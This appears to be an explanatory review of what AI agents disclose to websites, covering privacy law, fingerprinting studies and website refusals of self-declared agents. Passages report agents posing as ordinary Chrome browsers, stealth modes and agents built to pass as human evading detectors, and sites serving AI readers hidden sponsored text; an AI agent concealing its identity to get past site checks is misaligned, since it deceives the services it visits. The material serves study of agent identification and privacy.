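# What an AI agent should reveal about itself and its user to the services it visits

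## What can a service learn about a visiting AI agent and its user?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf. It can search a shop, add items to a basket or bargain with another company's software. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as systems that can find and book a flight without supervision. Such tasks require an agent to interact with other people's computers, and those people often want to know who is visiting and on whose behalf. They learn some of this without anyone deciding to tell them, because a web request carries technical details, an order includes a name and address, and a series of clicks can reveal a good deal about the person behind it. How much more the agent should reveal is disputed, because users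 have an interest in privacy and businesses have reasons to check their visitors.

The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for; legal texts and some papers call the user the "principal". The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT's agent. A service is anything the agent deals with, such as a website, a programming interface or another party's agent. Many websites also use an intermediary, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that filters their traffic.

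*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent's operator (which it calls the "deployer") generally has access to everything the agent produces, while a service provider knows only the outputs that concern its service. An operator may therefore hold a user's whole mailbox while a shop sees only a search and an order. What the operator already knows does not determine what the shop should learn.

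### What an agent does on a visit

An agent uses a website roughly as a person does. *Introduction to agents*, a guide for web developers (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2025), describes agents that click links and buttons, fill in fields and scroll. Some read a snapshot of the page with a vision model, and others read the text from the page's code. Both kinds plan, act and look at the page again, and the website can record each action.

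An agent can use a service through a programming interface, or API, instead of a web page. The agent sends a structured message, such as a product number and a quantity, and gets a structured reply. The service has no scrolling to observe, but it decides which fields the agent must fill in. Two common standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Kochar and colleagues audited 22 technology and AI companies in October 2026 and found that 16 used MCP in their own products and 5 used A2A.

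When agents pass information to other agents, it can reach parties the user doesn't know about. In an example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to book a trip. The agent reads the user's calendar and hands the booking to a travel company's agent, which books through its own tool and passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent. The name and dates have now reached three parties, but the user typically knows only about the first agent.

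### One request, with an example

In *SPILLAGE*, a study of what shopping agents disclose (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a user with type 2 diabetes asks an agent to find affordable glucose test strips. The agent can read the user's mailbox, which also shows a divorce and an income of $1,000 a month. One of the paper's sample prompts adds the sort of detail found in real mail: a metformin dose, a high long-term blood-sugar reading, and an insurer that pays for 50 strips a month when the patient needs 120.

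Suppose the agent opens an online shop's page of test strips. Its browser sends a request, a few lines of text that name the page it wants and describe the visitor. Five technical terms come up constantly in arguments about such requests:

- The user-agent string is the line in which the visiting software names itself, and anyone can fake it.
- The network address is the number to which the shop sends its reply, and it often shows whether the request came from a home connection or a data centre.
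- A cookie is a short text that the shop stores in the visiting browser, which returns it on later visits so that the shop can recognise it.
- The robots.txt file is a public notice on the shop's site that asks automated visitors to keep away from certain pages, and it has no power to stop them.
- A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

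An operator can sign an agent's web requests to prove that the agent is its own, but most web requests carry no such signature. If a service uses an intermediary, that company receives each request first and decides whether to let it through. The intermediary also guards many other sites, so it can compare the visitor with traffic there.

What the shop learns also depends on where the agent runs. An agent in the operator's data centre reveals the data centre's IP address, while one in the user's browser reveals the IP address of the user's home connection. The browser agent may also send cookies from the user's earlier visits, in which case the shop recognises a returning customer before the agent types anything.

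### What a service may want to know

Requests for an agent to "identify itself" run together at least five different things:

1. That the visitor is an agent. A shop may want to keep software out of a sale of scarce goods, or serve it a simpler page.
2. Which operator runs it. This gives the shop someone to complain to, or to block.
3. Whom it serves and with what authority. If the user later disputes the charge, the shop will want to show that the agent had permission to spend the money.
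4. Facts about the user, such as an address, an age, an illness or an income.
5. The agent's instructions or internal state: what the user told it to do, its spending limit, its reasoning, the model and software it runs on.

An agent can prove which company operates it without naming its user, and a shop can know the user's name without knowing whether the user allowed the purchase. A service could use the "agent identifiers" that Chan and colleagues discuss to learn whether it is dealing with an AI agent and which one, but their definition does not mention the user.

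The shop can come by each of the five in three ways. The agent may declare it, in a user-agent string, a form or a chat message. The shop may observe it, by recording traces that the agent leaves without meaning to tell anyone anything. Or the shop may infer it, by drawing a conclusion from what it has been able to record. European regulators have used nearly the same division for years: the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, separated data that people actively provide from data that companies observe or infer in its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020). For the test strips it might look like this:

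| What the shop learns | The agent declares | The shop observes | The shop infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor is an agent | "I am an automated assistant" | A long form completed in under a second | No person is typing |
| Its operator | A product name in the user-agent string | An address in a particular company's data centre | The agent is probably that company's |
| Its user and authority | A signed statement of permission to spend up to $60 | A cookie from last month's order | The same customer is back, and probably approves |
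| Facts about the user | A delivery address | A search for test strips, sorted by price | Someone there has diabetes and little money |
| Its instructions | "My limit is $60" | It drops every basket above $60 | The user set a limit of $60 |

The inferences in the last column are guesses. A cookie shows that the browser is the same, but not whether its owner authorised this order, and many well-off people sort by price. A wrong inference can still harm the user if the shop acts on it.

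An agent can also disclose information about its user by accident. Roh and colleagues sort these disclosures by channel (typed text or behaviour) and by directness. An agent might type "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into the search bar, which states the divorce outright, or "blood glucose for single mom", which implies it. Even if it types only the product's name, it might reveal the divorce by clicking a filter for the recently divorced, or hint at it by scrolling through party supplies for single mothers. In the paper's tests, clicks and other actions revealed much more than typing did. The observer in the paper only records what the agent does on the site and cannot see the user's request or the agent's reasoning. A real shop can also question the agent and change the page.

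A recipient can sometimes infer a fact that an agent leaves out. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for agents that check their disclosures before acting, describes cases in which the agent omits a protected fact but gives enough context for the recipient to infer it using existing knowledge. Filters that search an agent's output for forbidden words are unlikely to catch this, because the words never appear.

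### What the shop needs, and what it would merely like

To sell the strips, the shop needs to know which product the user wants, how many, where to send them, what name to put on the parcel and how it will get paid. It may also need some assurance that the payment is good.

A shop would also like the user's email address for sending offers, their date of birth, the name of the agent's operator and the prices the agent has seen elsewhere. The user's spending limit would be the most useful, because a shop that knew the limit would have little reason to charge less. There are legitimate reasons for wanting some of these details, such as preventing fraud, so the case for sharing each one should be considered separately.

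The shop has no business knowing about the divorce, the income, the metformin, the blood-sugar reading or anything else in the mailbox.

European law has a test for whether a company needs a piece of customer data or would merely like to have it. The French railway company SNCF Connect required online customers to give a title, "Monsieur" or "Madame", when they bought a ticket. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-394/23* (2025) that data are necessary for a contract only if they are "objectively indispensable", meaning that the contract cannot be properly performed without them. A title used to personalise marketing messages fails this test because the company could address everyone in neutral terms. The Court also allowed companies to collect data necessary for their legitimate interests, but not if the company had not told customers what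 the interest was, took more data than was strictly necessary, or had an interest that customers' rights outweighed.

The diabetes is harder to classify. Roh and colleagues count it as relevant, along with the choice of website, and count the divorce and the income as irrelevant. The diagnosis may help the agent pick a product, but the shop can sell test strips without being told about it. Even so, the order very nearly discloses it. In another case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the same court held that a customer's name, delivery address and choice of product amount to health data when someone orders pharmacy-only medicines online, even without a prescription and even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. Test strips are not medicines, so applying the ruling to them stretches it. But the court relied on the link between a person and a product's uses, which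 is at least as strong for test strips. An agent cannot hide the purchase from the seller, but it can avoid confirming the diagnosis or giving further details about it.

### Two standards for judging a disclosure

Data minimisation is the principle that only the personal data needed for a stated purpose should be shared. Its best-known legal form is Article 5(1)(c) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes for ...". Article 5(1)(b) requires those purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate.

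Whether information is necessary then depends on who states the purpose and how narrowly. Kochar and colleagues observe that companies tend to define purposes broadly, such as "improving services", and propose tying necessity to the task the user authorised. That is a better standard, but ordinary language can leave it unclear what information a task requires. If a user asks for something "affordable", knowing their income may help the agent decide what counts as cheap, but the shop doesn't need it. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its *Tech futures* report that the new risks of agentic systems include purposes set too broadly and agents that process more personal information than their instructions require.

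Contextual integrity, a theory by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, education or commerce. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five parameters, which are the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as with the subject's consent, in confidence, because a law requires it, or in exchange for money. A description must specify all five parameters because changing any one can make a proper flow improper. For example, a patient's symptoms may go to a doctor in confidence, but the doctor may not pass them to an employer.

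This theory favors existing norms by default, but a new practice can replace them if it better serves the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

The two standards agree about most of the test-strip order. The agent (sender) gives the shop (recipient) the user's (subject) address (type of information) so that the parcel can arrive (transmission principle). The address is necessary, and customers routinely give it to shops. The order doesn't require the agent to mention the divorce, and neither does retail custom.

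Data minimisation and contextual integrity can give different answers if the shop employs a pharmacist who answers messages. Suppose the agent orders the strips by product number and mentions to the pharmacist that the user takes metformin. The sale does not require that fact, so minimisation, measured against the sale, counts against sharing it. Sharing it is acceptable under contextual integrity, since patients commonly tell pharmacists in confidence what they take, and healthcare works better when they do. Nissenbaum rejects outright the idea that privacy is the same as data minimisation. Her theory requires information flows to be appropriate and has no presumption against flow as such. Roh and colleagues apply contextual integrity to shopping agents, but they remove the difference by assuming that the users' implicit transmission principle is that the agent passes on only what the task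 needs. Users probably do expect that with an ordinary shop, but it is less obvious that they expect it with a pharmacist.

A disclosure can also pass the test of minimisation and still be inappropriate. Suppose the shop offers a discount to customers below a certain income, and the agent finds the user's income in a letter from a divorce lawyer and fills in the application without asking. If the form asks only whether the income falls below the limit, it passes the test, because the shop needs to know this. But the disclosure breaks the terms on which the lawyer sent the letter, and the user never agreed to apply. Klepper and Kulikowski recommend that agents ask for confirmation before submitting a form with sensitive information, which would supply the missing consent. The GDPR's limits on reusing data might also rule out this disclosure, but as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues, the legal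 idea of "purpose" covers only part of what Nissenbaum's parameters cover.

Contextual integrity has its own gaps. Nissenbaum concedes that raw signals such as mouse clicks seem to have no meaning by themselves and so fall outside her theory's norms. People have customs about who may know someone's diagnosis, but not about who may know that a browser paused over a product. This gap matters a great deal for agents because clicks and pauses are much of the data a website gets from them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also reports that researchers disagree on whether to revise the theory for AI agents, supplement it or replace it, partly because one instruction can send an agent through many settings at once. Existing norms can guide someone buying test strips from a shop, but there are no customs yet for two agents haggling over the price.

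## What do agents tell websites today, and can silent agents be recognised?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025, and its records suggest that most agents tell websites very little. The 30 were chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, act on the outside world and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. To show public or commercial importance, it needed at least 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth $1 billion or already in certain AI safety or transparency schemes. The agents chosen were 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work.

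Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from websites, manuals, papers and company policies, and a second person reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. The researchers looked at some products through accounts and demos, but they did not test how any agent behaved. The Index therefore records what companies have written down, and an agent might disclose more or less than that on a real visit.

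The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the 30 products disclose by default that they are AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven companies publish a stable user-agent string for their product and the network addresses it uses, so a website can check whether a request bearing that name came from one of those addresses. Six products present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or other local addresses. At least 17 products are in neither group, and for many of them there is no public information on how they identify themselves to websites.

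The figure of 21 is weaker evidence about websites than it looks, because it covers disclosure to a product's own users as well as to third parties, and because the business platforms generally leave it to their customers to inform people. The figures on user-agent strings and signatures are more direct evidence of what a shop can learn.

### What changed in 2026

Google gave its agents a name on 20 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*. Agents that run on Google's own computers, such as the experimental Project Mariner, now include "compatible; Google-Agent" in a user-agent string that otherwise looks like Chrome's. Google also publishes the addresses these agents use, so websites can detect impostors that use the name but connect from other addresses. The agents generally ignore robots.txt, on the ground that a person asked for the page. Google has also begun to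 sign requests, but only a subset of them, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.

OpenAI now calls its agent's browser "ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser". Each request it sends carries a signature and the address chatgpt.com, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. When the programmer Simon Willison inspected the agent's requests in August 2025, the user-agent string identified the browser as Chrome, and only the signature headers mentioned ChatGPT. A site that checked only user-agent strings would therefore have mistaken the agent for a person using a browser, but it could have confirmed who ran the agent by checking the signature.

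Many of the names that AI companies publish belong to their crawlers, which are programs that collect pages in bulk, and not to their agents. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, a 2026 study of the software that fetches pages for AI products, recorded strings that name Meta's and Perplexity's crawlers. Blocking a company's crawler does not necessarily affect its shopping agent. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) sent seven agents to a test site behind Cloudflare's free filter, with its AI bot rules switched on. The filter stopped requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, which came from the companies' servers. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, which run in a browser on the user's computer, still completed their tasks. Of the seven agents, the filter fully stopped only Manus, which the paper lists as Meta's and which appears in Cloudflare's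 directory of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think the filter probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself.

Whether an agent identifies itself seems to depend more on where it runs than on which company makes it. OpenAI signs the requests of its cloud browser, but Wang and colleagues list its Atlas browser, which runs on the user's computer, among the agents that do not sign. Perplexity's Comet doesn't sign either, and its failure to identify itself led to the company's dispute with Amazon. Agents on users' computers go unidentified partly because an operator can publish the addresses of its data centre but not a list of its users' home connections. Signatures would solve that problem, but operators also have an incentive not to identify their agents, because a fifth to a quarter of the websites tested in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) refused an agent that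 declared itself.

### Recognising an agent by its traces

A website can try to recognise a silent agent by fingerprinting, which means collecting traces the visitor did not choose to declare. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a fingerprinting system called MARK and tested it on their own seven-page website. The site included two identical-looking buttons of which only one worked, a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and a reply that arrived after a delay.

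Six agents visited the site 30 times each. Three were the open-source programs AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and the other three ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three older crawlers made 30 visits each. The researchers then trained a classifier that combines the results of 200 decision trees, each of which sorts visits through a chain of simple questions, such as whether the pause between two requests exceeds a certain length. In each of 30 rounds, they held back one visit by each kind of visitor, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the held-back visits.

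| Traces | What the website records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The pace of the visitor's requests | 86% |
| Connection | How the visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection | 77% |
| Headers | What the request states about the browser, and whether the statements fit together | 82% |
| Behaviour | Pointer movements, key presses and scrolling | 100% |
| All four | | 100% |

The perfect scores cover only the agents and the people, because the crawlers do not run the scripts that record behaviour. The crawlers' connections and headers were enough to identify them almost every time.

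Accuracy can mislead when one kind of visitor is rare. If one visitor in 100 is an agent, a detector that calls everyone human is 99% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of visits labelled "Claude", say, that really came from Claude. Recall is the share of Claude's visits that received that label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

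F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Claude makes 30 visits, and a detector labels 40 visits as Claude's, 24 of them correctly. Precision is 24/40, or 0.6, recall is 24/30, or 0.8, and F1 is about 0.69. The "macro" F1 that Kang and colleagues report is the average F1 across all kinds of visitor, with each kind counting equally. It is useful because overall accuracy can hide a failure on one kind of visitor. In their results, the classifier using connection traces was 77% accurate overall, but its F1 for the Gemini agent was zero because it never identified that agent correctly.

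With all four kinds of trace, macro F1 passed 60% after three requests. Loading a single page often takes more than three, so a site could make a first guess before the visitor clicked anything. That guess would be a poor basis for turning customers away. Some errors would harmlessly mistake one agent for another, but macro F1 does not measure how many people the classifier mistook for agents.

### Does the result hold elsewhere?

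The perfect score depends a good deal on the test site. Every visitor saw the same pages under the same instructions, so the classifier could learn how each agent handles those pages. For example, MARK recorded which pages each visitor opened, and four of the six agents skipped the page with the delayed reply in all 30 runs. Another website would offer different or fewer clues. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may change with the site's design, and they did not test the classifier on new versions of the agents.

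Thirty people are also too few to show that the system rarely mistakes a human for an agent. A detector that wrongly flagged one person in 20 would have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors on 30 people, and few shops would accept losing 5% of their customers. All 30 used the researchers' laptop, to keep the participants' own addresses out of the logs, so the connection and header traces labelled "human" may partly describe that laptop.

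Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, in which seven agents each made about 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or post in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. A classifier trained on all three tasks achieved an almost perfect F1 from behaviour alone. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding technical details of the browser raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Behaviour is therefore less reliable on an unfamiliar task than MARK's perfect score suggests, but combining it with browser details works fairly well. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance. The classifier using behaviour alone needed about three minutes, and most of the agents had finished by then.

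Websites can recognise agents from technical traces alone, without observing their behaviour. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) collected 1,383 visits to their test sites and distinguished six agents from one another, from ordinary automation tools and from human visits with 99.3% accuracy. With the network address alone, accuracy was only 60%. Cloud agents were the easiest to recognise because they run on uniform machines, while an agent on the user's computer shares most of its traces with the user's own browser. The human visits came from only two machines, both belonging to the researchers, so the study provides little evidence of how often such a system would misclassify visits from the public.

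The two studies disagree about OpenAI's agent. Fayolle and colleagues could recognise it perfectly from its connection, but in MARK the connection gave an F1 of only 0.46, because the connections of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agents looked nearly identical. Kang and colleagues suspect that the three agents shared underlying components. If so, a fingerprint can identify the set-up an agent runs in more than the agent itself, and a site would have to learn a new fingerprint whenever the set-up changed.

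Another weakness of older detectors is that they sort visitors only into humans and bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) found that three out of four such detectors mistook between 30% and 39% of an agent's sessions for human ones. Adding "agent" as a third category removed these errors. However, the comparison favours the improved detectors, because the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out, while the agent filled in forms, searched and read articles. Some of the difference between the human and agent sessions may therefore come from the tasks. The bots were also simulated, and the study used only one agent set-up, with Claude controlling Chrome.

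Agents that try to hide do not always succeed. Kang and colleagues left testing such agents for later work, but the improved detectors of Choudhary and colleagues still caught every agent session, even those that replayed real people's pointer movements. Fayolle and colleagues found that the stealth modes some agents offer often made them easier to recognise. However, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that existing detectors do not flag the behaviour of an agent designed throughout to pass for human.

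Some websites could identify the AI model behind an agent, as well as the product, from its clicks, scrolling and timing. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that did research on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. F1 scores ranged from 45% for the hardest case to 96% for the easiest, while guessing would give about 7%. These scores applied only when the same program connected the model to the browser in training and testing. A classifier trained with one program did little better than chance on another, but training on both brought F1 back to between 74% and 81%. This matters to users because a hostile site that knows the model can choose attacks known to work against it.

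### Who can recognise a silent agent?

A small website may not notice an agent that doesn't identify itself, but a well-equipped one will probably recognise an ordinary agent before long. A small shop typically has its server logs and perhaps a free filter. In tests by Wang and colleagues, six of seven agents got past such a filter and finished their tasks. Fayolle and colleagues found that the agents OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome could get past every off-the-shelf defence tested, although the researchers' own classifier could recognise both.

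Like the researchers, a large retailer or an intermediary can record behaviour, gather examples of known agents and retrain its classifier when those agents change. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that reliable recognition needs large and varied data, which favours companies that see a lot of the web's traffic. Such companies could probably recognise most silent agents, though this is an inference from laboratory results, since Wang and colleagues tested only Cloudflare's free service. The inference is reasonable because the researchers recognised agents using a few thousand visits and standard software.

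This recording also affects people's privacy, because a site cannot tell in advance which visitors are agents and so has to collect everyone's traces. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research on 150,000 people in which a minute of browsing was enough to remove 78–85% of a user's anonymity. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent runs on the user's own computer, the technical traces largely describe the computer. A site that stores them to recognise the agent may therefore also be able to recognise the user when they next visit in person.

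## What happens to agents that say what they are?

When an agent declares itself, a website doesn't have to recognise it from its traces, but many websites respond by turning it away. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* provides the best evidence, from visits to thousands of popular sites in October 2026 under 16 different names. About one site in five refused an agent that gave the name of a well-known AI product, and most of those refusals disappeared when the same software called itself Chrome. Cloaking, or showing one kind of visitor a different page from the one others get at the same address, was much rarer.

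Some companies openly refuse AI agents. United Airlines rewrote its contract to bar them from buying tickets, according to Rijo's *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (2026). Amazon blocks shopping agents while some other retailers accept them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) reports that Walmart's site welcomes agents, but that American Express has warned customers that agents signing in with customers' credentials may no longer be able to connect. A ban is easiest to enforce against agents that declare themselves, though it can also cover those that don't.

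### How the study isolates the effect of a name

The researchers built a measurement system called PARALLAX and started from a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains. They dropped domains that did not return a web page to Chrome and merged those that belonged to the same site, which left 4,705 sites. PARALLAX fetched the home page and up to two other pages from each site.

Fetching a page once as Chrome and once as ChatGPT, then comparing the results, doesn't reliably show how a site treats agents that identify themselves. An agent's software usually differs from a browser in several ways, so the site may be reacting to something other than the name. Pages also change between visits as headlines rotate and shops reorder their products.

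To deal with the first problem, PARALLAX used the same program on the same connection for every visit and changed only the user-agent string. The program copied the way Chrome sets up an encrypted connection. To deal with the second, it fetched each page repeatedly over a minute or two, first and last as Chrome. In between, it used the other 15 names in random order, with a third Chrome visit at a random point. A refusal counted only if all three Chrome visits succeeded.

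To find altered pages, PARALLAX cut the main text of each copy into overlapping runs of five words. The difference between two copies is the share of all their distinct runs that appear in only one of them. PARALLAX then calculated:

change = (agent's copy compared with the more similar Chrome copy) − (first Chrome copy compared with the last)

Suppose the two Chrome copies of a news page differ by 0.10 because the headlines rotated. If the agent's copy differs from the more similar Chrome copy by 0.12, the change is 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05. If it differs by 0.40, the change is 0.30 and PARALLAX flags the page as altered. PARALLAX also counts added sentences separately, to catch short insertions that would barely affect this score.

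On the third Chrome visit, which tested for false alarms, PARALLAX wrongly recorded a refusal on 0.2% of sites and an altered page on 0.9%. Without the corrections, a comparison of the text would have flagged 7.2% of sites for Chrome and 7.7–8.9% for the AI names, so ordinary changes would have looked like cloaking. PARALLAX also found 97% of the changes the researchers planted in their own test pages.

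### How often do websites refuse a declared agent?

ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User are on-demand fetchers, programs that open a page when someone asks an AI assistant about it. They are simple agents that read pages but don't fill in forms or buy anything. GPTBot and ClaudeBot are crawlers that collect training data. The "unknown bot" used a name that belongs to no company.

| Name declared | Sites refusing, university network | Home connection | Data centre |
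|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Unknown bot | 5.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 15.2% | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 22.7% | 13.9% |

Only 5.7% of sites refused the unknown bot, so about three quarters of the refusals of ChatGPT-User seem to be due to its name. Sites refused the name Googlebot, which belongs to Google's search crawler, about as often, so they were not singling out AI. When the researchers revisited the refused pages four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names happened again.

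The comparison excluded any site that refused even Chrome from the data centre, which can only lower the rate there, so the low data-centre figures do not show that websites prefer visitors from data centres. The university figures also count a site if it refused the agent on any of up to three pages, while the other two columns cover only the home pages of a sample of 2,000 sites. Still, the order of the names was nearly the same on all three connections.

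Some sites also refuse agents that run a real browser and say what they are. The program behind the table fetches pages without running their scripts, so the researchers repeated the test with a full Chrome browser that called itself ChatGPT-User. Of 1,028 sites, 19.3% refused it. The scriptless program was refused by 10.4% of the same sites even when it called itself Chrome, because some sites reject anything that is not a full browser.

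Because of that second group of sites, a false name prevents most refusals but not all. When the scriptless program declared Chrome instead of an AI name, 61% of its refusals disappeared on the university network and 69% on the home connection. An operator whose agent declares itself honestly therefore gives up access it could have had by lying. The researchers think this explains why one AI company switched to a generic browser name, and they cite Cloudflare's August 2025 accusation that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers.

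Shopping and travel sites, where a shopping or booking agent would go, refuse agents especially often. On average, the on-demand fetchers were refused by 29% of shopping sites and 37% of travel sites, compared with 12% of sites about software, though the travel figure is based on only 83 sites. Shopping and travel sites also refused the unknown bot more often than most, which suggests that their operators object to automated visitors generally. Smaller sites refused the fetchers less often, with refusals from 8–11% of those ranked between 10,000 and one million.

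### Who decides to refuse them?

Intermediaries carry out most refusals. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the sites in the study but account for 75% of the refusals. Among sites behind Akamai, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the unknown bot, which looks like a general filter against automation. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused the unknown bot, which looks like a rule about particular names. An outside visitor cannot tell whether a site's owner chose the rule or left a setting unchanged.

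Owners have financial reasons to choose such rules. An executive quoted in Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* said the savings from not serving bots can almost cover the price of a publisher's blocking service. Some sites also want to be paid, and about 4% of the refusals in the PARALLAX study were requests for payment.

Many of these rules treat an AI company collecting training data the same as a person's agent opening one page. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI name, 726 refused all eight names tested, 350 refused only the training crawlers, and 16 refused only the on-demand fetchers. A user's agent may therefore be refused because of a dispute about training data that doesn't involve the user.

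An agent usually cannot find out about a refusal in advance. Sites whose robots.txt did not forbid on-demand fetchers accounted for 88% of the refusals those fetchers met. Liu et al. (2025) had already observed such refusals of Anthropic's crawlers. Conversely, 62% of the sites whose robots.txt forbade a fetcher served it anyway. An agent that obeys robots.txt would therefore miss pages it could have fetched, and would still be refused by some sites whose robots.txt does not forbid it.

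Obeying robots.txt might also lower the quality of what an agent reads. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Their figures cover crawlers in general, so they do not show how often a user's agent ends up with a worse source. But Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* reports that 71% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block bots that fetch pages for live answers, so the problem probably affects users' agents too.

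A site's refusal can change what an agent tells its user. PARALLAX gave six open-weight models either a normal page or the notice that a refused visitor gets, and asked for a summary and a description of what the site offers. A seventh model judged whether the user would get materially different information. After subtracting the differences that arise between two ordinary visits, PARALLAX found that refusal changed the answers on 83–100% of pages, depending on the model. The models had to answer from a page with almost nothing on it, so this result is unsurprising. A more capable agent could tell its user about the refusal or look for another source.

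### Do websites refuse genuine agents too?

Anyone can type "Claude-User" into a user-agent string, so a site that refuses requests with this name may be refusing AI agents or only impostors. To find out which, the researchers used Claude to have Anthropic's own fetcher open 326 pages, 180 of which had refused the researchers' imitation of it.

The real fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the imitation. It declined to open another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and the sites blocked it on only 2%. On pages that sites had served to the imitation, it succeeded 95% of the time. Most of the sites that refused the imitation would therefore serve the real fetcher, much as sites have long refused visitors that call themselves Googlebot but connect from an address Google does not list. If the same proportion held for whole sites, the 17.7% refusal rate for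 Claude-User would fall to about 4%, but this is a rough estimate because the check counted pages and the main survey counted sites.

This is encouraging for Anthropic, but it is little evidence about other operators. The researchers tested one company's fetcher, and websites may treat a less familiar company differently. The real fetcher differed from the imitation in both its network address and its software, so the check cannot show which of them got it in. The researchers recommend digitally signed requests so that operators can prove who they are without owning a published range of addresses, but they did not test signatures here. The fetcher also only read pages, and a shop that lets an agent read about a product may still refuse to let it sign in or pay, as the announcements by United and American Express suggest.

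For now, a large company loses little by declaring its agent, because websites already recognise its addresses and can confirm the name. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home may be just as honest but loses much more by declaring it, because they can't prove the name is real.

### Do declared agents see different pages?

Altered pages were far less common than refusals. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of sites sent the AI names different text than they sent Chrome, but 2.9% also did this to the unknown bot. Only 0.3–1.7% of sites therefore seem to have changed the text because of an AI name, often for technical reasons. For example, some sites normally build pages with scripts that run in the visitor's browser, but send known crawlers a finished copy because many crawlers do not run scripts.

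The researchers read the suspicious passages by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text they did not send to the browser. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one had added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text whenever a visitor gave an AI name, but omitted it for people and Googlebot.

The publisher was Time, according to a report that the researchers cite. In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested pages from Time's website under different names. He received an ordinary web page of about 303,000 bytes as Chrome and a plain-text version of about 13,000 bytes as ClaudeBot. The list of inventions he received as ClaudeBot included questions and answers promoting Ally Bank that did not appear in the version for people. The Register has replicated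 the finding, according to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*.

*How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026) reports advertisements on about a quarter of the pages Lane requested under AI names. The advertisements came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the page. Lane also corrected his own mistake, which shows why PARALLAX holds the software constant. Using a common command-line program, he at first found that Time blocked ChatGPT-User and GPTBot, a result Schmalbach also reported two days after Lane's article. When Lane sent the same names from a different program, Time served both of them the pages with advertisements. He concluded by elimination that Time's filter had reacted to how the first program set up its encrypted connection.

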